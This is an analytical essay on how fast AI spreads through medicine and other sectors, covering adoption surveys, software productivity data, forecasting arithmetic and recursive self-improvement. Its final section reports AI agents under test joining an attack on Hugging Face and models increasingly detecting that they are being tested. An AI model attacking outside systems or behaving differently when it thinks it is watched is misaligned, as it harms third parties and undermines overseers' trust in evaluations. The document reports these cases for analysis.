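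Narayanan and Kapoor have not changed their argument to suit the evidence, since their original essay already distinguished between adopting a technology and reorganising around it. But the complaint is right about their general framework, because almost any history of AI would be consistent with the idea that effects come through use and that several things can delay use. The complaint doesn't apply to the forecasts they attach to the framework, which can be proved wrong because "decades" could turn out to be too long and strong AGI could arrive within ten years.

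In slides presented at a World Bank conference, Narayanan matches capability with benchmarks, products with studies of whether people do better with them, early adoption with surveys, and adaptation with economic indicators. A large rise in the number of patients each doctor treats could therefore refute a claim about adaptation, but a record score on a medical exam or a survey in which every doctor reports using AI could not.

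The table lists a possible medical test for each disputed step. The thresholds are arbitrary, but agreeing on some in advance would make it harder for either side to reinterpret the results.

| Claim | Observation that would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Risky uses spread slowly until someone shows they are safe | Half of eligible patients use a potentially harmful autonomous system within five years of its launch, before any good prospective study | The autonomous eye exam had such a study and still reached almost nobody in five years, but hospitals installed Epic's sepsis models before large independent tests |
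| Regulators and organisations enforce the limit | Most US states allow AI to prescribe without a doctor's review by 2030, and health systems use it widely without testing it in stages | Utah waived its rules but kept staged testing |
| Better models do not remove the limit | Clinics change only the model, and a large trial finds that patients do better | No such trial, though Epic's second model gave earlier warnings than its first |
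| Organisations change slowly | A national health service treats a fifth more patients per doctor within ten years of introducing AI scribes, and can trace the gain to them | Too early to tell |

One surprising result would not refute the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe a median outcome and some tools will always spread faster than others. Several such results, in different countries and for different tools, would be hard to reconcile with it.

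The slow spread of a medical AI product supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument only if the product has been tested and works. The strongest evidence would be a tool that trials had shown to help patients, that regulators had cleared and insurers paid for, and that most hospitals still did not use ten years later.

Penda could test the claim about better models fairly directly. It could keep AI Consult, its staff and its drug supply unchanged, and randomly assign visits to GPT-4o or a newer model. With about 32,000 patients in each group, the trial could detect a plausible drop in treatment failures. If failures fell, the old model had been limiting patients' outcomes. If the newer model improved clinicians' decisions again but patients did no better, the cause would more likely lie in the clinics or the illnesses, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

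## Which other sectors share medicine's frictions

Anyone who uses medicine to forecast how fast AI will spread through the rest of the economy assumes that similar obstacles slow it down elsewhere. Some do, since self-driving cars can also kill people and lawyers also need licences. But few sectors face all of medicine's obstacles, and some face hardly any.

The table compares medicine with five other fields on six features that affect how fast AI spreads or produces benefits. The entries are broad judgements about the United States and have many exceptions. For example, most software bugs are a nuisance, but a bug in a flight-control program can bring down an aircraft.

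| Field | Cost of an error | Licensing | Liability | Who pays | Speed of feedback | Need to reorganise work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Can kill | Doctors need licences, and many AI devices need clearance | Malpractice and product claims | Mostly insurers and public schemes | Minutes to years | Often large |
| Software | Usually small and reversible | Rarely any | Contracts usually limit it | The employer or the programmer | Seconds for a failed test, months for an unpopular product | Small to start, larger to gain much |
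| Law | Can cost a client money or liberty | Lawyers need licences | Malpractice claims and court sanctions | Clients, often by the hour | Days to years | Moderate |
| Finance | Loses money, sometimes at many firms at once | Firms and many advisers need licences | Fines and lawsuits | The firm itself | Seconds for a trade, years for a loan | Moderate |
| Driving | Can kill | Drivers need licences, and driverless services need permits in some states | Shifts from the driver towards the company | Passengers and freight customers | Immediate for a crash, but serious crashes are rare | Small for passengers, large for fleets |
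| Veterinary care | Can kill an animal | Vets need licences, but AI devices need no clearance | Malpractice claims, usually for small sums | Mostly owners | Minutes to years | Small to moderate |

Medicine differs most clearly from the other five sectors in how AI tools are paid for. A bank that saves money with AI keeps the savings, and a programmer who wants a coding assistant can buy one, but a clinic may have to persuade an insurer to pay for a tool whose benefits go to the patient. Driving is closest to medicine in the harm an error can do, and law is closest in its control over who may practise.

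### AI use by industry

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function, including tasks such as drafting emails. According to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), 19.8% of businesses were using AI in the period ending 3 May 2026.

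The table adds several industries from LendingTree's *Big Companies Are Racing Ahead on AI*, a company tabulation that matches the Bureau's figures for finance and retail. The older industry figures come from *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025). The older national figure and the newer professional services figure come from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note.

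| Industry | Narrow question, first half of 2025 | Broad question, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (includes software publishers) | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Education | 15.1% | 34.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 33.9% |
| Professional services | 19.2% | about 33% (end of 2025) |
| Health care and social assistance | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| All businesses | about 9% | 19.8% |
| Retail | – | 14.3% |
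| Construction | – | 12.3% |
| Transport and warehousing | – | 7.6% |

Health care is well behind finance and information but close to the average for all businesses. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, puts the standard errors for individual industries at about 1 to 3 percentage points, so health care's small lead over the average may be due to chance, but its lead over transport is too large to be. The two columns can't show how fast AI use grew in any industry, because the new wording alone raised the reported rate. Allen found that the increase between the two versions ranged from 47% in professional services to 159% in manufacturing.

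Hospitals and clinics are slow mainly by comparison with other knowledge work. Shops and building firms use AI less than they do, even without needing FDA clearance or a billing code to try it. That doesn't mean shops and building firms face worse friction. In the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the most common reason businesses gave for not planning to use AI was that it did not apply to them, followed by not knowing what it could do. Friction isn't holding back a roofing company that has no use for AI, so counting it as a slow adopter would overstate how much friction there is outside medicine.

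The Bureau also counts a two-doctor practice the same as a chain of hospitals. Most American firms are tiny (about 57% have fewer than five employees, according to Allen), and big firms use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) covers about 117,000 businesses that answered a longer set of questions between November 2025 and early 2026. The response rate was around 10%. The paper found that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used it.

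Hospitals are probably ahead of small practices too, but Nguyen and colleagues could not check, because the Bureau withholds the hospital figures to protect confidentiality. Allen adds that the official categories may make health care look slower to adopt AI than people expect. Drug companies count as manufacturers and life science laboratories as professional services, and both probably use a lot of AI.

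Medicine looks quicker in surveys of workers. In November 2025 about 41% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, and the share was 63% in finance and 62% in professional services. The AMA's figure for doctors a few months later was 72%. The comparison somewhat overstates doctors' lead, because the AMA also counted older kinds of AI and because a bank's workforce includes cashiers as well as analysts. Even so, it gives no sign that doctors are slower than other professionals to start using AI.

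Much of the AI use in other industries is also for tasks outside their main work. Among firms that use AI, 52% use it for sales and marketing and 45% for strategy, while production and distribution are among the least common uses. A bank that drafts its advertisements with AI counts as an AI user even if people still make every loan decision. Doctors likewise started using AI for notes and reading before they used it much for diagnosis.

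### Law, finance and driving

The Census Bureau's industry figures put lawyers in the same category as accountants, engineers and advertising agencies, so the 33% for professional services is weak evidence about law. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu and Talwalkar, 2025) draws on interviews with 16 people about AI in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector. Only two of them worked in law, so the interviews can suggest explanations but are too few to measure adoption.

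The interviews suggest that lawyers have readily adopted AI for *e-discovery*, the search through large collections of emails and other files for evidence. Journalists and public officials use similar tools, but doctors may not. A likely reason is that lawyers can read each document the software finds before relying on it. Documents the software misses are a bigger worry, but tired human readers miss some too.

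Lawyers were more reluctant than people in the other fields to let AI adapt their messages to different readers. One participant said it was "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work. That sort of friction can arise without a regulator, and it may fade as more lawyers admit to using AI. Another participant raised a problem that better software would not solve. When a court uses a computer's score to judge whether someone will reoffend, a defence lawyer cannot cross-examine the score as they could an expert witness.

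Law has one advantage over medicine in catching mistakes, because the other side in a case has a strong reason to look for them. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief that cited fake cases generated by ChatGPT. The opposing lawyers could not find the cases. Nobody has a comparable incentive to check a doctor's notes unless a patient sues.

Finance is evidence that regulation alone does not keep adoption slow. Banks and insurers answer to several regulators, yet about a third of firms in the sector use AI. By a narrower measure that excludes AI used only for office chores, their use more than doubled in the year to September 2025. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed nearly 750 executives, also found the largest productivity gains in finance and high-skill services.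 Those gains are the executives' own estimates, and executives who have paid for AI may judge it too favorably.

In finance, rules often followed the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, give the example of the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with measures such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. Firms had been free to automate trading before anyone knew it could go wrong in this way. Regulators would find it much harder to take that approach with a device that might injure patients, because they can limit a financial loss by halting trading but cannot undo a death.

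Driving has the opposite pattern, with heavy caution and slow spread. Waymo opened a taxi service without human drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and six years later most Americans still cannot hail a driverless taxi. The company has to show in each city that its cars can handle driving there. The share of transport businesses that use AI, 7.6%, does not show how far self-driving vehicles have spread, because a haulage firm counts as a user if it writes its invoices with a chatbot.

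However, for much of the two decades that self-driving cars took to reach the public, they could not drive well enough. No vehicle finished the first big American race for driverless cars, in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The two decades are therefore not comparable with a lag that starts when AI matches professionals. Driving is good evidence that safety-critical AI takes a long time to develop, but weaker evidence that society is slow to accept it once it works.

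### X-rays of dogs and cats

Veterinary imaging is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Software that checks a dog's chest X-ray for an enlarged heart does much the same job as software that checks a person's. But in the United States, the FDA does not require companies to get clearance before selling devices for animals. Owners pay most bills themselves, so the product does not need a Medicare billing code. The law generally treats pets as property, which keeps most damages small.

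If clearance, insurance and lawsuits were what held back medical AI, vets should have adopted it sooner, because they face lighter rules. They have gone further in one respect, since they can buy software that reads an animal's X-ray and sends the clinic a report within minutes, without a radiologist checking it. Few human patients could get such a report from an American clinic, so lighter rules seem to bring autonomous products to market earlier.

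It is much less clear how many vets use AI to read X-rays. The Census Bureau's categories don't help, because they group veterinary clinics with law firms under professional services. The American Animal Hospital Association and Digitail, a company that sells software to clinics, surveyed almost 4,000 veterinary staff and students around the start of 2024. About 39% had used some kind of AI tool, close to the AMA's figure for doctors in 2023. People interested in AI were probably more likely to answer, and the question covered chatbots as well as imaging. The survey therefore cannot show whether vets use AI to read X-rays more than doctors do, but it doesn't support the idea that vets adopted AI much faster because they are free of medical regulation.

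The evidence that the products work is also thin. In a 2025 joint position statement, the American and European colleges for veterinary radiologists said that no commercial imaging product met their standards for transparency, validation and safety. Their members earn fees from reading X-rays, so they have the same mixed motives as the radiologists who wrote to the FDA in 2020. But a company that needs no clearance has less reason to pay for a large independent study. Without such a study, a vet can't easily tell a good product from a poor one. Early deployment may therefore come with weaker evidence of benefit, as it did with Epic's first sepsis model.

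Other differences would make the comparison hard to interpret even with better figures. Specialist veterinary radiologists are scarce, so the alternative to AI is often a general vet reading the X-ray alone. That should make AI more attractive than it is in a hospital with its own radiologists. But an owner who cannot afford treatment may have little use for a more precise diagnosis. Developers also have to handle animals as different as a pug and a greyhound, often with fewer expertly labelled images than they would have for people.

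Some of these differences should speed up adoption and others should slow it, and nobody knows how large they are. A useful study would take a random sample of veterinary clinics, record the share of X-rays on which the AI's report was the only opinion besides the vet's, and follow the animals to see whether the treatment was right. If that share were high and the animals did well, regulation would look like a major cause of delay in human medicine. If vets mostly ignored the reports, loosening the rules in human medicine might achieve little.

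### Software without a regulator

Programmers seldom need a licence, and their tools don't need regulatory clearance. A failed test can reveal a mistake within seconds. If regulation were the main reason medical AI is slow to bring benefits, AI should bring large benefits to software development soon after adoption.

Programmers adopted AI quickly. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in June 2022. It suggested code as the programmer typed. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) lists 14 coding agents that appeared between early 2024 and July 2025. These agents can edit files, run tests and correct their own errors. By mid-2026, Copilot and these agents had taken one to four years to spread. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates from a sample of 160,000 programmers on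 GitHub that AI writes 29% of the functions (small units of code) that Americans produce in the Python language.

The effect on finished software has been much smaller. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers using Microsoft's usage records. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI at the time might have been using it privately.

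The table shows how much each kind of activity grew after developers had adopted all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. A *commit* is a saved set of changes, a *pull request* is a request for colleagues to accept changes into the project, and a *release* is a packaged version for users.

| Activity | Level after adoption (1 = no change) |
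|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, because people still had to review the code and decide what to release. Autocomplete alone raised commits by about 40%, and adding the first kind of agent brought the increase to about 140%.

Demirer and colleagues describe each stage of production as a combination of what AI supplies, A, and human effort, H. With equal weights, an assumption made here to keep the example simple, output is

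Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The developers' figures fit a value of about 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. If A and H both start at 1, output is also 1. With human effort held fixed, doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A tenfold raises output by just under 26%. Even an unlimited supply of AI code cannot raise output by more than 26%. This ceiling would be higher if AI's part of the work had more weight, but there would still be a ceiling as long as people could not speed up their own part.

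Even more of the gain is lost before it reaches users. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in the Apple and Google app stores, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, an older site for free software. Since mid-2025, the number of new products has risen sharply at Apple and Chrome, risen less at Google, and changed little at SourceForge. But total use of new products in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. MIT Sloan reports that downloads and user reviews did not rise to match the number of new products. A growing share of new apps had hardly any users.

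The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover the good ones, and the study cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which nobody has to find in an app store. A hospital's programmers might have greatly improved its booking system, for example, and download counts would not include it.

The large increases at the start of the chain may also be overstated. Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and may do so just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI, and by confirming that adopters had not already been speeding up. But they cite a randomised trial from 2025 in which coding agents made experienced programmers 19% less productive. *Who is using AI to code?* estimates that code contributions rose by only 3.6%, though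 it averages over all programmers, including those who barely use AI.

A gap between use and benefit therefore exists even without medicine's regulation. Lighter rules might lead hospitals to use more AI, but people would still have to act on its output, just as programmers still have to review code. The evidence for this gap is stronger in software than in Penda's clinics, because app store data cover the behaviour of millions of people, while Penda's trial was too small to detect a plausible benefit.

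The gain in software is sizable. At 2% annual growth, output takes about 13 years to rise by 30%. If the extra releases were as valuable as the old ones, programmers who adopted AI would have gained more than a decade of ordinary growth in about four years. The app store figures suggest that the extra releases are worth less, but without data on companies' internal software, nobody can say how much less.

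Evidence from other businesses is weaker. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) cites an MIT project's estimate that about 95% of companies' generative AI pilots have no measurable effect on profits. Costa, who works for a technology services company, blames poor integration and unchanged work routines rather than weak models. That may be right, but pilots are small by design and seldom have a comparison group. A large company could also save several salaries with AI and see no change in its accounts.

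### How much one slow sector should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster wants to predict how long it will take half of the potential users in another sector to adopt AI once it matches professionals on tests. Slow adoption in medicine should lengthen the forecast, but by less than many people would guess. This example uses invented numbers to show the method.

Before looking at medicine, the forecaster's median for any sector is 8 years. It makes sense to work with the natural logarithm of the lag, because 16 years and 4 years are then equally far from 8. The forecaster is unsure about three things, each with its own standard deviation on the logarithmic scale:

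- The general level of lags across the economy, 0.5.
- How far a single sector differs from that general level, 0.7, or roughly a factor of two in either direction.
- Errors in measuring the lag, 0.3.

The forecaster then observes a lag of 16 years in medicine. The surprise is

ln 16 − ln 8 = 0.693.

Only part of it says anything about other sectors, since medicine may be unusual or the measurement may be wrong. That part is the variance of the general level divided by the total variance:

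0.5² / (0.5² + 0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.25 / 0.83 = 0.301.

The forecast for another sector therefore rises on the logarithmic scale by 0.301 × 0.693 = 0.209, and the new median is

8 × e^0.209 ≈ 9.9 years.

Medicine took twice as long as expected, but this raised the forecast lag for the other sector by less than a quarter. The uncertainty hardly shrank in proportional terms. The 80% range for the true lag was about 2.7 to 24 years before the observation and about 3.5 to 28 years after it.

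Suppose the forecaster had expected from the start that medicine would take twice as long as other sectors. The median for medicine would then have been 16 years, so the surprise would be ln 16 − ln 16 = 0 and the forecast for the other sector would stay at 8 years. The next table shows the effect of this and other changes to the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Median forecast for the other sector |
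|---|---|
| None | 9.9 years |
| The forecaster expected medicine to be 1.5 times as slow | 8.7 years |
| The forecaster expected medicine to be twice as slow | 8.0 years |
| Sectors differ much less (0.3 instead of 0.7) | 12.0 years |
| The other sector tends to be slow when medicine is (a correlation of 0.5 between their differences from the general level) | 12.1 years |
| The forecaster also observes a lag of 4 years in software, with no prior reason to expect a short one | 8.0 years |

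The fifth row is the reason to compare sectors' features before comparing how fast they adopt AI. A forecaster could reasonably assume some correlation between medicine and driverless taxis, because both can kill people and need a long safety record. There is much less reason to assume one between medicine and software or advertising, so evidence from medicine should count for little in those sectors, and could count for nothing if the contrast is strong enough.

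The choice of 8 years is also open to dispute. Goldschlag points out that the share of employed American adults who used a computer at work took 13 years to rise from about 25% in 1984 to 50% in 1997. A longer starting lag makes sense if AI resembles office computers, and a shorter one if it resembles social media, which went from 5% of adults to over 40% in five years.

How much forecasters should change their forecasts depends most on what they expected of medicine beforehand. Medicine's strict licensing and slow trials were well known long before today's medical AI, as was the estimate that research takes 17 years to reach practice. Most forecasters should therefore have expected medical AI to spread more slowly than average, which puts them nearer the third row of the table than the first. They should also have expected software to adopt AI quickly, so its fast adoption is weak evidence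 that other sectors will be fast. The flat use of new apps is more informative, because few people would have predicted it in a field with so few of medicine's frictions.

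## Rapid AI progress and delayed impact

A takeoff would begin inside AI laboratories, which have few of the obstacles that slow AI down in hospitals. Medicine's slow use of AI is therefore weak evidence about how fast AI's capabilities can grow. It is also a poor guide to how soon AI could do serious harm, but it is better evidence about how long people would wait for the benefits.

Forecasters who do not separate capability, impact and risk can seem to disagree when they don't. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. (Language models drafted most of this RAND report, and human researchers checked it.) They also cite a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave even odds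 that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but put the full automation of labour at 2116. Small changes in wording can move such answers by 10 to 15 years, so the 69-year gap is only a rough estimate of the delay. Still, many AI researchers evidently expect a long wait between capability and use.

Nobody knows whether a takeoff will happen. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the International AI Safety Report that progress could plausibly stall before 2030, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research.

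### Acceleration that customers never see

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI research would start to feed on itself. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, so that it doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the computing power. In their basic model, progress in A keeps speeding up, even with a fixed number of researchers and chips, if

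a + b × c > 1.

- a is the percentage change in the rate of new discoveries when A rises by 1%. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find.
- b is the percentage change in that rate when AI capability rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage change in capability when A rises by 1%.

With invented values of a = 0.3, b = 1 and c = 0.5, the sum is 0.8, so growth slows down unless developers keep adding people or chips. If better models doubled b to 2, the sum would be 1.3 and growth would accelerate by itself.

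This condition does not depend on hospitals or other customers. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to grow for AI research to accelerate. A model could become superhuman at making code run faster while hardly improving at running a clinic, perhaps because there is much less good data on clinics.

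Customers still matter because a company with more revenue can buy more chips, which help it build better models. Slow adoption could therefore hold back a takeoff that depends on sales. But the revenue need not come from sectors that adopt AI slowly. An AI company could grow quickly by selling to programmers while hospitals were still negotiating their first contracts.

### Few frictions in the laboratory

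An AI company that builds a better coding model can give it to its own engineers the same day. It does not have to persuade an outside buyer or get an insurer to pay, and it needs no professional licence to let AI edit its training software. Engineers can often measure immediately whether a change makes a program run faster. A failed experiment mostly wastes computing power, whereas a failed medical experiment can injure someone.

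Computing power is the most obvious remaining friction. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. If AI produced ideas ten times as fast, most of them might go untested until more chips were available.

AI may also help with only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power that process needs to zero, the other would use as much as before, so overall efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, which fade once the unimproved part becomes the bottleneck.

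In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a social obstacle to progress. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades. The essay cites a study of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. If AI multiplied the number of papers without changing which ideas researchers take seriously, progress might increase much less than output.

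### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's own figures suggest that AI is doing a growing share of the company's research. In "When AI builds itself" (June 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work.

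AI can do a large share of the work without making progress faster. Among the developers in the Microsoft data, for example, lines of code rose far more than releases did. Sarma and colleagues also warn that if each advance is harder than the last, companies may need more automation just to keep progress at its current rate.

So far there is no sign that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks this progress, combines many tests into a capabilities index. The top score on the index rose by about 15 points a year from April 2024 to the end of 2025, nearly twice the earlier rate. But this acceleration began when Claude wrote hardly any of Anthropic's code. In Epoch's September 2026 update, the rise since September 2024 is about 14 points a year, so the pace has stayed roughly steady while Claude's share of the code has risen sharply.

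Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They calculate that progress would become self-sustaining if each extra point on Epoch's index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents arrived.

That makes the feedback loop about 9/15 = 0.6 times as strong as it needs to be. Even so, the effect could be large. If the loop stayed at that strength for long enough, their equations imply that algorithmic progress would settle at about

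1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

times the speed that the same growth in researchers and experiments would produce without AI's help. At 12% per point the multiple would be 5, and at 13.5% it would be 10. These are long-run values, so they do not contradict Epoch's steady trend, but they show that AI research could become much faster without crossing the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also see evidence that the return per point is rising, and they do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

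The 9% itself could be far off, because it relies on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers. In the 2025 trial that found experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI, the programmers believed it had made them 20% faster.

In the 2025 debate *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, asked Narayanan to imagine that outsiders could see AI companies letting their systems act as team leaders, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. Narayanan replied that this would substantially change his views. Anthropic's 26% is a step in that direction, but people still supervise the work, and the figure covers research rather than the whole company.

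### Could AI clear its own path?

People who expect fast change argue that medicine's past delays involved software that could not help with its own adoption. A far more capable system might connect itself to a hospital's records, learn the local routines and train the staff. Sarma and colleagues describe this argument and add that competition between companies and countries would make everyone more eager to adopt AI.

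Narayanan and Kapoor hold that better design cannot remove limits outside the software. In AI as Normal Technology, they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that were not slowing it down, because earlier software has already made the easy improvements.

Air traffic control is good evidence that the existence of better technology does not guarantee its adoption, but it is weaker evidence about an AI system that could plan the replacement, write the software and run both versions side by side until everyone trusted the new one. Sarma and colleagues doubt that today's adoption figures can settle the dispute, because the optimists' claim is about systems far more capable than any that hospitals have used.

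Whether better AI can shorten a delay depends largely on whether the delay comes from a technical problem or from someone's decision. A sufficiently good engineer, human or AI, can connect software to hospital records. But patients decide whether to join a trial, and although AI could explain the trial better, it could not agree for them without taking away their right to refuse. Better AI can even make some people more opposed to using it, as in the model of doctors who lobby to protect their fees.

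| Cause of delay | What far more capable AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | Write and check applications, contracts and claims | The reviewers' right to say no |
| Integration | Connect systems and adapt them to each clinic | Permission to use the records, and staff willing to change |
| Trial design | Choose better treatments, doses and measures | Some testing on people |
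| Recruitment | Find suitable patients quickly | The number who exist and agree |
| Follow-up | Find early signs that predict the final outcome | Time for the disease to run its course |
| Legislation | Draft a bill and estimate its effects | Votes, elections and court challenges |

### A five-year trial in a ten-year revolution

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes the best-known optimistic case for medicine in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines AI capable enough to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", designing experiments and directing the people or robots who carry them out. He predicts that within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, biology and medicine would make as much progress as human researchers alone would make in 50 to 100 years.

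Amodei is very sceptical that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because cells take time to grow and researchers have to repeat some experiments. But he blames much of the slowness of clinical trials on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, so a trial needs many patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the first messenger RNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei argues that two months might have been enough. He expects a very effective drug to take about a year from start to finish.

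A hypothetical trial of survival shows the limits of this reasoning. With the usual treatment, 60% of patients with a certain cancer are alive after five years. An ordinary new drug raises that to 70%, and an excellent one designed by AI raises it to 80%. By the formula used earlier for eye screening, a trial needs about 710 patients in total to detect the ordinary drug's benefit and about 160 to detect the excellent drug's. Hospitals enrol 30 patients a month. The table gives the time for each stage in months.

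| Stage | Ordinary drug, normal paperwork | Excellent drug, fast paperwork | Excellent drug, result read at two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and approval | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Recruitment | 24 | 5 | 12 |
| Follow-up of the last patient | 60 | 60 | 24 |
| Analysis and review | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 108 | 69 | 40 |

The better drug and faster paperwork cut the trial from nine years to just under six. Even if every other stage took no time, the trial would still need five years of follow-up, so it could run at most 1.8 times as fast as the original.

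The last column avoids some of that wait by counting survivors after two years. If each group's yearly death rate is constant, 60% survival at five years corresponds to 0.6^(2/5) = 81.5% at two years, and 80% corresponds to 91.5%. The gap is narrower, so the trial needs about 360 patients, but it ends after three years and four months. However, a drug that only postponed deaths from the second year to the fourth would look excellent at two years even though it had saved nobody by the fifth. AI might find a blood test or scan that predicts long-term survival, but researchers would have to check the prediction against patients they had followed for five years. Existing records would help only if the new drug worked in much the same way as old ones.

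Amodei allows for "a few tries" before a treatment works. Two of the 69-month trials in a row would take eleven and a half years, which is longer than the whole revolution he predicts. Three of the 40-month trials would just fit into ten years. Researchers could also test 20 excellent drugs at the same time, but they would need about 3,200 willing patients with the right cancer. Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to refuse a rapid expansion of experiments on people, and think that refusal would be right. Amodei's vaccine example favours his case partly because infections show up within months.

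His prediction is therefore most plausible for treatments with large, quick effects. It is least plausible for drugs that slow ageing, where he notes that the process takes decades. Patients might still benefit before the final proof, since regulators can approve a very promising drug early and keep collecting data.

Amodei also claims that new drugs, unlike many technologies, generally reach patients once they exist. The studies of research delays suggest he is too confident, since new findings took a median of eight years to enter British guidelines. But a drug avoids some of the obstacles that an AI tool faces. A doctor can prescribe a new pill in the same visit and through the same pharmacy as an old one, without the new equipment and routine that the AI eye exam needed. Patients might therefore benefit sooner from drugs that AI helped discover than from AI in the clinic.

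### Harm without adoption

Automating every job would require even the most cautious users to adopt AI, and Cotra includes those in medicine and law among them. But a single reckless or malicious user might be enough to cause the first catastrophe. She adds that regulation and people's preferences hold back harmful uses less than helpful ones.

Some harms from AI do not depend on customers adopting it. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to an August report by METR, which evaluates AI systems. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Tests are also becoming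 less reassuring, because models more often detect that they are being tested.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI rather than when laboratories develop it. They expect organisations to give a system important powers only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They would counter misuse mostly with defences outside the model, such as filters that catch fraudulent emails and checks on orders for biological materials. AI can strengthen these defences, for example by finding weaknesses in software before attackers do.

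The reply works well for accidents in hospitals, because an AI system that is not in use cannot prescribe the wrong drug, but less well for the attack on Hugging Face, which came from agents in a test. Narayanan and Kapoor could count any test that can reach outside computers as deployment. But such tests can happen long before customers adopt a product, so slow adoption would offer little protection.

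Slow diffusion could also increase the danger, because defences have to spread too. A hospital that takes years to install a useful AI tool may take just as long to replace software that attackers already know how to break into.

In the debate with Cotra, Narayanan was fairly confident about cybersecurity but thought the world was in a terrible position on pandemics, with or without AI. Cotra asked what he would do if a randomised trial showed that AI could guide random high school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer to control the materials, but could accept some form of pause in AI development if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the capability from attackers. For cybersecurity, he wants regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the one DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended in 2016. Such contests would measure whether defenders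 are keeping up, which surveys of AI adoption cannot do.
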